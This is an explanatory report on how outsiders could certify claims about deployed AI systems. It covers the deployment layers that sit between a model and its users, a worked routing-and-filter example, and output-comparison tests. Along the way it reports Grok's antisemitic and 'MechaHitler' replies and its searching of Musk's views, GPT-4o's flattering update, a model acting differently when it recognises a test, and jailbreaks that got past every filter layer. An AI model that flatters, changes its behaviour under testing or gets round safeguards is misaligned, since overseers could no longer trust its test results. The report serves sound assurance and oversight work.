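# Independent Certification of Claims About Deployed AI Systems

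## Claims about deployed AI systems and who checks them

Companies that offer AI systems to the public publish statements about them, such as how a system scored on a benchmark, what share of dangerous requests it refuses, which version is running, and what the company filters out. A deployment claim is a statement about how an AI system behaves, or how its provider controls it, as users encounter it. The company that makes such a claim is usually the one that checks it. Under independent certification, another body would check the claim and formally state whether the system meets criteria set in advance.

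Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, which outsiders routinely check. By September 2026, industry, state legislatures, Congress and the US executive branch had all proposed ways to change that, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI, and others would have a government body approve systems before release.

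### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network alone, defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Users rarely use a model by itself. The provider adds standing instructions, filters, tools and automatic switching between models, and the deployed system is the model together with these additions.

The same model can respond differently depending on how it is deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the 5.2 versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic sent the shared 5.1 model single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas,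 and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. The harmless rate was 94.67% through the API, the interface that software developers use, with no standing instructions. It was 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of the production instructions. The harmful rate was therefore roughly eleven times lower on claude.ai, at 0.47% compared with 5.33%, although the weights were the same. Neither figure is the rate a customer would have met, because Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

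The claim "Fable 5.1 gives harmless answers 99.5% of the time" is true of one configuration and false of another, so anyone checking it has to know which configuration the claimant means.

### Four kinds of claim

Performance claims give a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model must learn to solve. OpenAI notes that it changed two settings in the software that runs the model on this test, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the versions it tested. Such a claim is false if the system did not get the score under the stated conditions, or got it by a method that the test was meant to exclude. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered a score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01%, after better detection found nine more problems that the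 model had solved in unintended ways.

An accurate score for a model may also fail to describe the deployed product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The drop does not prove that Astra had seen the earlier flaws, because the newer items may be harder. But the version ordinary customers got at launch refuses to write such attacks, so neither score describes the system deployed to them.

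Safety-behaviour claims concern what a system refuses or avoids. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), against 59% for its predecessor. A lower refusal rate on new requests of the same type could falsify that claim, as could a stricter definition of "refuse". For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic's graders marked many such answers as failures, while a lenient grader would have recorded them as refusals.

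A claim about a model's safety behaviour can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a finding from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal states tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, so the figure gives reason to doubt test results but cannot be used to correct them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in tests does not establish reliability across settings.

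"This is the version we tested" is an identity claim. It is false if the weights, instructions or filters differ from those in the test, or if another model answers. Anthropic is careful in its claim for Fable 5.1, specifying the final snapshot (one fixed, identifiable version of the model), near-final instructions and no production safeguards. Product names are less precise. OpenAI mentions in a footnote that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat mode is "slightly different" from GPT-5.6 Sol in its API. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. The safeguards that redirect these queries triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

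That switch is also the subject of a control claim ("we filter Z"). The claim fails if the filter does not exist, misses what it is meant to catch, is off for part of the traffic, or has changed since the company described it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, so a certificate describing the June filter would have been out of date within two months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic itself disclosed, where an internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging for a group of contractors. Someone testing the public product would presumably have found the filters working.

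### From a test to a certificate

A hypothetical provider claims that at most 0.5% of harmful requests to its assistant get a harmful answer. This looks like a safety-behaviour claim, but it also depends on identity, meaning which assistant it covers, and on control if a filter helps meet the limit. The claim permits 5,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests, and it leaves open which requests count as harmful, who judges the answers and how long it holds. The limit is realistic, since Fable 5.1's harmful rate on claude.ai was 0.47%, give or take 0.08 points, a range that includes 0.5%.

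People use "test", "audit" and "certificate" loosely in this field. The standard definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Brundage and colleagues provide a glossary for AI. The definitions below follow both sources closely, except in the meaning of certification.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the 0.5% claim |
|---|---|---|
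| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Send 10,000 harmful requests and count the harmful answers |
| Evaluation | Any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation running it | Run the test, then study which requests got through and why |
| Audit | Gathering evidence and judging it against requirements set beforehand | Compare fresh results, the provider's records and its filter logs with the 0.5% limit |
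| Assurance | The confidence that an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and work behind it | Low if the auditor saw only the public app, higher with logs and internal records |
| Certification | A formal statement by a body other than the claimant that stated criteria have been met | "This configuration met the 0.5% limit on these dates" |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an assessor is competent and independent enough to certify others | A national body approves the laboratory that issued the certificate |

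Tests, evaluations, audits and certification usually build on one another. A test is one form of evaluation, evaluations supply evidence for an audit, and the auditor reaches a conclusion with some level of assurance. Someone then reviews the work and decides whether to certify, and a certificate records the decision. Accreditation applies to the certifier, not the AI system. These steps can also occur separately, since an auditor can review a company's paperwork without testing anything, and a company can publish a test without an audit.

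ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms that something already happened, such as a score, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. The 0.5% claim needs both, because it comes from last month's sample and a regulator cares more about whether it will hold for next month's users.

A certificate also depends on rules set before the assessment begins. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes five layers, in order: a law sets a broad duty, a standard turns the duty into specific requirements, an agreed procedure sets out how to assess them, tools and metrics are used to carry out the procedure, and certification comes last. When Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to AI fairness and incident reporting, they found gaps that included missing assessment procedures. Without an agreed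 procedure, each certifier of the 0.5% claim would have to invent its own test.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the provider of the thing being checked, and the resulting formal statement is called a declaration. Most of what AI companies publish is in this category; Anthropic, for example, says that it ran the majority of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. ISO/IEC also count an outside consultant's work as first-party if the provider controls it. This matters in AI because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outside assessments they allow.

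A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tries out an assistant before buying it. ISO/IEC also place regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

In the strict sense, only a third party can certify. If a consumer regulator tested an assistant itself, that would be second-party testing, and ISO/IEC have no special term for the formal statement of conformity it might issue. The wider sense in the table, a statement by any body other than the claimant, is more practical for AI because, under some current proposals, government would do the certifying.

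### The case for outside checking, and its weak points

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They reason that a provider knows more about its system than the public does, gains when people believe a favourable claim, and cannot publish everything people would need to check it. If all of this is true, the public can neither test the claim properly nor safely take the provider's word for it, and the remedy is an expert who sees the confidential material and reports on it.

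People who read a company's claims about its AI system clearly know less about the system than the company does, because published results rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. But an outside assessor may also know less than the company. Most current assessors work from public information and public products, while the company has the logs, the training history and the staff who built the filters. Relying on a poorly informed assessor instead of the company could leave everyone knowing less.

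This objection seems decisive against outside checkers who have no access to the system, but much weaker against those who do. Checking a claim takes less knowledge than building the system. To check the 0.5% claim, an assessor needs harmful requests that the provider has not seen, the configuration that users get, and a scoring rule. Outsiders have also found problems that insiders missed. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems in time for developers to fix them before release. Control claims are harder to check, as the contractor episode suggests, because the evidence is inside the company.

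On the second premise, Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Companies do still publish unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests through the API worse than its recent models did. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A provider that makes false claims also risks its reputation and, in some places, legal penalties.

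All of that is evidence of candour, but readers cannot tell from the bad results a company publishes how many it left out. A company's results can also be biased without anyone lying, because the company chooses the grading rule, the settings and the configuration, and each choice affects the score. OpenAI's benchmark tables give the best score at any effort setting, which makes the model look better, while Anthropic's strict grading of harmful answers makes its model look worse. An outside assessor would make these choices instead of the company, though an assessor paid by the company may develop a similar bias.

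Secrecy is the most contestable of the three premises. Some of it is clearly justified, because details of how safeguards work help people break them and published test questions can end up in training data. But it is also convenient for a company to say that it can't disclose something, and a confidential audit may still leave the public unable to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues hold that AI companies could and should publish more than they do. The premise therefore supports outside checking only of what a company cannot reasonably disclose.

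Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that independent checks would help. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records that some also warned of box-ticking and of "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. CDT warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. On criteria, NTIA answered that audits should at least be able to validate claims about performance, limitations and controls. Validating a claim is easier than judging whether a system is "trustworthy", because the claimant has already supplied the standard, provided the claim is precise enough to be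 shown false.

NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) puts the burden of proof on the companies that release AI systems, but it also reports the worry that compulsory certification before release would favour large incumbents, who can afford it, over new entrants. The agency judged it impractical to require certification for all AI systems. It saw more promise in voluntary certification, if rigorous and independent enough, and recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems.

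## What stands between a model and its users

A test of a model and a test of the product built on it can give different results, as Fable 5.1's harmful-answer rates on the API and on claude.ai showed. The difference comes from the deployment layer, which is everything in the deployed system except the model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that many changes after release happen in this layer, while current governance rules mostly concern the model. A certifier would have to record something different about each of the layer's many parts.

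### System prompts

A system prompt is standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message. A language model produces its answer from all the text it receives, so one line added to the system prompt can affect every conversation. Providers also train models to give these instructions priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to follow the system message over a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions over a user's.

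The best-known failures happened at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's code review, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

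Less than two months later it happened again by a different route. On 7 July xAI updated code upstream of Grok, which brought outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI blamed. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the first of these did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone relying on the published prompts would have had the wrong text.

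Ordinary product changes can also have unexpected effects. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted its coding assistant, Claude Code, to be less wordy, so it added an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a broader set of tests run after users complained. On one of these tests, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

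A certifier therefore needs the full prompt the model receives, including anything the surrounding software adds, and not just the file the company stores. If the text is confidential, the certifier can keep a copy and publish only a digital fingerprint. The certifier should also record who can change the prompt and who must approve changes. US lawmakers asked xAI similar questions in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office. They asked whether xAI had followed the same process before each update and whether its testing had shown any warning signs.

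### Moderation filters

A moderation filter is a separate classifier or rule that blocks or alters a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI launched GPT-5's reasoning models with a two-stage filter for dangerous biology. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category.

OpenAI reports that the first stage caught 96.0% of biology content, and that the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. The filter blocks an answer only if both stages flag it, so if both rates held for the same traffic, it would catch about 80% of dangerous material, the product of the two rates. It may do better on ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built the hard set partly from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. More than a third of what the second stage flagged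 in the hard set was acceptable. A provider can usually reduce such false alarms by raising the threshold for a block, but then the filter misses more dangerous material.

A certificate for a filter should identify the filter's version, its threshold, the traffic it covers, and the test set used to measure any stated catch rate. It should also specify what happens after the filter flags something. Some filters withhold the answer, others cut it off midway, and the one on Fable 5 passed the conversation to an older model.

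### Routing

Routing is the automatic choice of which model or setting answers a request. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them, based on factors such as the difficulty of the question and whether the user asked it to think hard. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously, using signals such as when users switched models, so the division of requests between the two models could change without a new release. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

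On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and its fast model 6.6%. How safe GPT-5 was on these prompts depended on which model answered.

OpenAI has changed its routing rules several times since:

- In September 2025 it began testing a system that could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this in a post that Willison (2025) quotes.
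- In October 2025 it started sending conversations that showed acute distress to an updated fast model, having previously sent them to reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- In December 2025 it stopped switching free users to reasoning models automatically, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The router had raised those users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025).
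- In March 2026 it made automatic switching a setting that paying users could turn on or off, as described in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

Not all of these changes would matter for a safety claim. At the jailbreak rates above, an increase in reasoning use from 1% to 7% would lower the combined failure rate only from about 6.5% to 6.2%. But that assumes the router routes harmful requests the same way as others, and a router that responds to the content of a conversation probably doesn't.

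The model a user gets also depends on their plan. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers got GPT-6 Sol. Free users and subscribers to the Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, while the "Pro" reasoning option kept using GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A claim about "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" therefore covers at least three models. A certifier would have to list every model that can answer, including fallbacks, along with the routing rule and the share of relevant requests each model gets on each plan. Outsiders can't easily work this out. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that offer their models through an API and found none that disclosed the route in its API responses.

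### Retrieval, tools and memory

With retrieval, the system looks up documents or web pages and adds them to the text the model reads, so its behaviour can change even if the provider changes nothing. In July 2025, people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got what xAI called "undesirable results". The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier incident in which Grok called itself MechaHitler. When people asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said, to align itself with the company. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had adjusted the prompts in response. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also promised to fix the model itself so that it would stop consulting Musk's views.

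A test run the week before the meme spread would have missed the surname problem. For retrieval, the certificate therefore needs to state when the tests were run, which sources the system could search, and whether it read live pages or stored copies. Live pages also let attackers hide instructions in text that the model reads, so the certifier should test for that separately.

Tools let a model act as well as answer, for example by running code or sending an email. Permissions determine which of these actions it can take and on whose accounts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a sealed test environment that can only read data. The same product with credentials for a bank's live systems poses a different risk. The paper proposes recording the model version, the surrounding software and its settings, the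 tools, the credentials, the hosting platform, the person accountable and when all this was in force.

That works for a bank with a few dozen agents but not for a consumer product. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents in ChatGPT that have their own cloud computer. Each user chooses which apps to connect and what the dot may do on its own, so there could be nearly as many configurations as users. Hsu and colleagues propose a workaround for platforms on which people build their own agents. The platform claims a ceiling, which is a set of actions that the software prevents any session from exceeding. A certifier can check the ceiling without inspecting every agent, and a single counterexample refutes it. However, a ceiling covers only containment, not how well an agent does its permitted work.

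Memory carries information from earlier messages or conversations into the current one. Companies often release it to some users before others. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), everyone was due to get GPT-5.5 Instant when OpenAI made it the default in May 2026, but only Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got the enhanced personalisation at first. The same named model could therefore receive quite different inputs for two different users.

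Memory within a single session can also fail. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. A certifier who always starts with a new account and a short conversation would miss this kind of problem, so the certificate should state how old the test accounts were and how long the conversations ran.

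### Sampling, reasoning budget and numerical precision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software draws one. Settings such as temperature control how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Because of this randomness, a request that the system refuses once may succeed on another try. If a request has a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has about a 5% chance of getting at least one. A certificate should therefore give the sampling settings and the number of attempts per request.

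Two faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 affected this step. A misconfiguration sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The other fault, in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, disrupted the selection of likely tokens and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

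The reasoning budget is the amount of thinking that the system allows before an answer. More thinking generally gives better answers but takes longer and costs more, so companies adjust the budget often. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two of its settings in ChatGPT. It also shortened a third, called Extended, by mistake, and didn't restore it until 4 February. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning setting in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. Users could have switched back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the default is the setting a certifier most needs to test.

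Companies don't always rerun safety tests at each setting. GPT-5's most expensive mode ran the reasoning model with extra parallel computation, and OpenAI treated safety results from the same model without that extra computation as "strong proxies" for this mode. That may well be right, but a certifier who accepts it should state it as an assumption.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A company can save memory and money by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, for example from a 16-bit format with 65,536 possible values to an 8-bit format with 256. This is called quantization. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably class it as a change to the model, since the rounded weights are different numbers. But the company serving the model often does the rounding at deployment and keeps the same product name. Rounding may have little effect on answers, but nobody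 can be sure that a refusal rate is unchanged without testing the rounded version. The certificate should give the precision of both the stored weights and the calculations.

### Chatbots, APIs and third-party hosts

The same model often reaches people through a chatbot, the developer's API and cloud companies that host it. Each can have its own prompt, filters, hardware and faults. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and says it holds them to strict equivalence standards.

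In August 2025 a routing error sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, but less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform. The first figure is an hourly peak and the second is apparently an overall rate, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. An assessor who tested Claude only through Google would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

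Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems as well. In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. An outside assessor may well face the same limit.

The Claude Code faults of 2026 had the opposite pattern from those of 2025, affecting Claude Code and two related products while the API worked normally. Many outside evaluators use an API because it is easy to automate, and an assessor who did so would have passed a product that was failing its users. Third-party hosts may also alter the model. Six of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall scored met three of their four transparency criteria, and the main gaps were incomplete disclosure of quantization and of upstream changes to the model. A certificate should name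 the product, host and hardware that the assessor tested, and should not extend to others without evidence that they behave the same way.

### When the model itself changes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. This time the fault was in the model. OpenAI went back to an earlier version and adjusted that version's system prompt. It later said that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than further training does. It trained GPT-5 directly to flatter less, and the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's flattery test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better).

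A record of the exact weights would have revealed the GPT-4o update but missed both Grok incidents, and a record of the prompt would have done the opposite. Sometimes outsiders can't tell which part has changed. The Decoder reports that Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. Either retraining or some other control on the server could explain that.

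A company can also test one model and release another. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. Meta did mention that the tested version was experimental, but a reader could easily have assumed the score applied to the released model.

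### The 0.5% claim, worked through

Suppose that the hypothetical provider who promises at most 0.5% harmful answers uses two models. Model A gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests and model B to 6%, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5's two main models on some jailbreaks. A router sends 80% of harmful requests to A and 20% to B, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers. If *w* is the share of harmful requests that goes to A, *a* and *b* are the two models' harmful rates, and *c* is the filter's catch rate, then the rate that users see is

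(*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*) × (1 − *c*).

Before the filter, this gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. The filter lets a tenth of that through, so users get harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests, and the claim holds comfortably. The weights of A and B are the same in every row below.

| Harmful requests to A / B | Filter catches | Harmful before filter | Harmful answers users see | Within 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
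| 80 / 20 | 90% | 2.0% | 0.20% | Yes |
| 50 / 50 | 90% | 3.5% | 0.35% | Yes |
| 80 / 20 | 70% | 2.0% | 0.60% | No |
| 50 / 50 | 70% | 3.5% | 1.05% | No |

The claim is more sensitive to the filter than to the router. With a 90% catch rate, the provider could send up to 80% of harmful requests to the worse model and still meet the limit. With 80/20 routing, the claim fails if the catch rate drops below 75%. A certifier could make the certificate more useful to a regulator by including these margins with the 0.2% figure.

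The routing share in this calculation is the share of *harmful requests*, which may differ from the share of all traffic. If B handles 20% of all messages but half of the harmful ones, the 50/50 row applies even though the provider's dashboard shows 80/20.

The calculation also assumes that the filter works equally well on both models' answers, which may not be true. Developers may have tuned the filter on examples from one model, and the other may phrase harmful material differently. A safer model's few failures may be subtle cases that are also harder for a filter to catch. The filter also may not cover both models. OpenAI's system card describes the two-stage biology filter as running on the traffic of GPT-5's reasoning models, and doesn't describe it for the fast model. If the provider in the example ran its 90% filter only on A, users would get harmful answers to 1.28% of harmful requests.

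A test of the whole system may not reveal that the filter catches more of one model's harmful answers than the other's. Suppose it catches 99% of A's and 84% of B's. With 80/20 routing, the filter catches 90% of harmful answers overall, which gives the same 0.2% as before. If the router then sends 60% of harmful requests to B, the simple formula predicts 0.40%, which is within the limit, but the true figure is 0.58%. The certifier has to measure the filter on each model separately to detect this.

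OpenAI made a similar assumption when it reused the filter models from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, without repeating their standard tests for GPT-5. Other evidence suggests that the filter worked fairly well with the reasoning model. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples from an outside jailbreak competition and concluded that the filter would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really violations. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI said it was patching that jailbreak. Safeguards that usually fail independently can still fail together against an attacker who is trying to beat all of them.

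### Is it enough to evaluate the model?

Someone might argue that a certifier should skip this bookkeeping and test only the bare model. The weights largely determine what the system can do, and one good evaluation could serve every product built on them. The bare model also looks like the worst case. If it meets the limit without safeguards, and safeguards only add safety, the deployed system must also meet the limit.

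This test would reject many true claims. In the example, each model alone fails the 0.5% limit, but the system meets it comfortably. Real systems depend on their safeguards in the same way. On a set of hard biology prompts from expert testers, GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and OpenAI relied on the filter to catch them.

A filter that just withholds answers can only add safety, because withholding an answer can't create a harmful one. It's less clear that a safeguard adds safety when it replaces one answer with another. A filter that redirects requests to a second model, for example, helps only if that model handles them better. A provider that trusts its filter might also put less effort into training the model to refuse, which would leave the provider exposed wherever the filter is off, as Anthropic's filter was for a group of contractors.

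Much of the deployment layer serves purposes other than safety. xAI's three lines were meant to make Grok engaging, web search was meant to make it better informed, and routers and reasoning budgets exist largely to save time and money. Any of these can make a system worse than the bare model, so an assessor can't assume the bare model is the worst case. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

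Model evaluations are still useful. They are the most relevant evidence when the deployment layer disappears, for example if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. They can also make certification cheaper, since several deployments can share the same results. Hsu and colleagues use vendors' assessments this way, accepting them as evidence about a product but tying the final claim to a particular deployment.

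## Whether the system tested is the system served

One model evaluation can cover several products only if they all run that model. Chain of custody is the checkable link between the system an evaluator tested and the system users now get. The phrase comes from criminal law, where it means the record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence.

A provider can name a version without proving that the version is running. It might print an identifier in a safety report and return the same identifier with each API response, but because the provider writes both, a match shows only that its statements are consistent. Proof requires evidence that the provider could not easily produce while running something else. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim without such evidence "fragile", meaning that it may well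 be true but no independent party can reproducibly check it.

### What providers publish

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall released the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much outsiders can see of the link between the system tested and the system served. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety reports, plus four for third-party hosts. They applied it to nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and to seven hosts.

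One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and cited evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the providers. The totals, which ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of 37, are therefore somewhat uncertain. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero.

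| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general product name points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
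| A way to verify that the API serves the evaluated system | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic provides partial evidence that the system it tested is the system it serves. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed identifier. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers must also rely on Anthropic's assurance that the identifier calls the released snapshot.

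OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. The API offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which of them produced the scores, so an auditor repeating its jailbreak tests would not know which snapshot to call. Even the right snapshot might behave differently on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not.

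DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the name pointed to ten successive releases. DeepSeek documented them, but an undated evaluation of "deepseek-chat" could describe any of the ten. The version behind a chatbot is even harder to identify, because none of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

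All this concerns what outsiders can see. A provider may well keep an exact internal record of which release each evaluation covered, and a certifier with access to that record could trace much of the path from evaluation to deployment. The certifier would still have to confirm that the record matches what the servers are running.

### Comparing outputs with a reference

Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable way to check which model is being served. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and that a system prompt could often make them claim another identity. Comparing answers word for word fails too. Across 100 prompts with random sampling turned off, answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines, probably because of small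 differences in hardware and software.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole spread of answers instead:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. This is their similarity.
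3. The distance between the two sources is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average within the API answers, minus twice the average between the two sets. If both sources are the same model, this is close to zero.
4. The auditor shuffles the two sets together and splits them at random many times, to see how large a distance chance alone produces. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of these, the sources differ.

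With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as rounding the weights or watermarking the text, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect rounding to 16 bits. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

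A failed test shows that the outputs differ on the sampled prompts, but not why. A pass is less informative. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that passing does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only those prompts.

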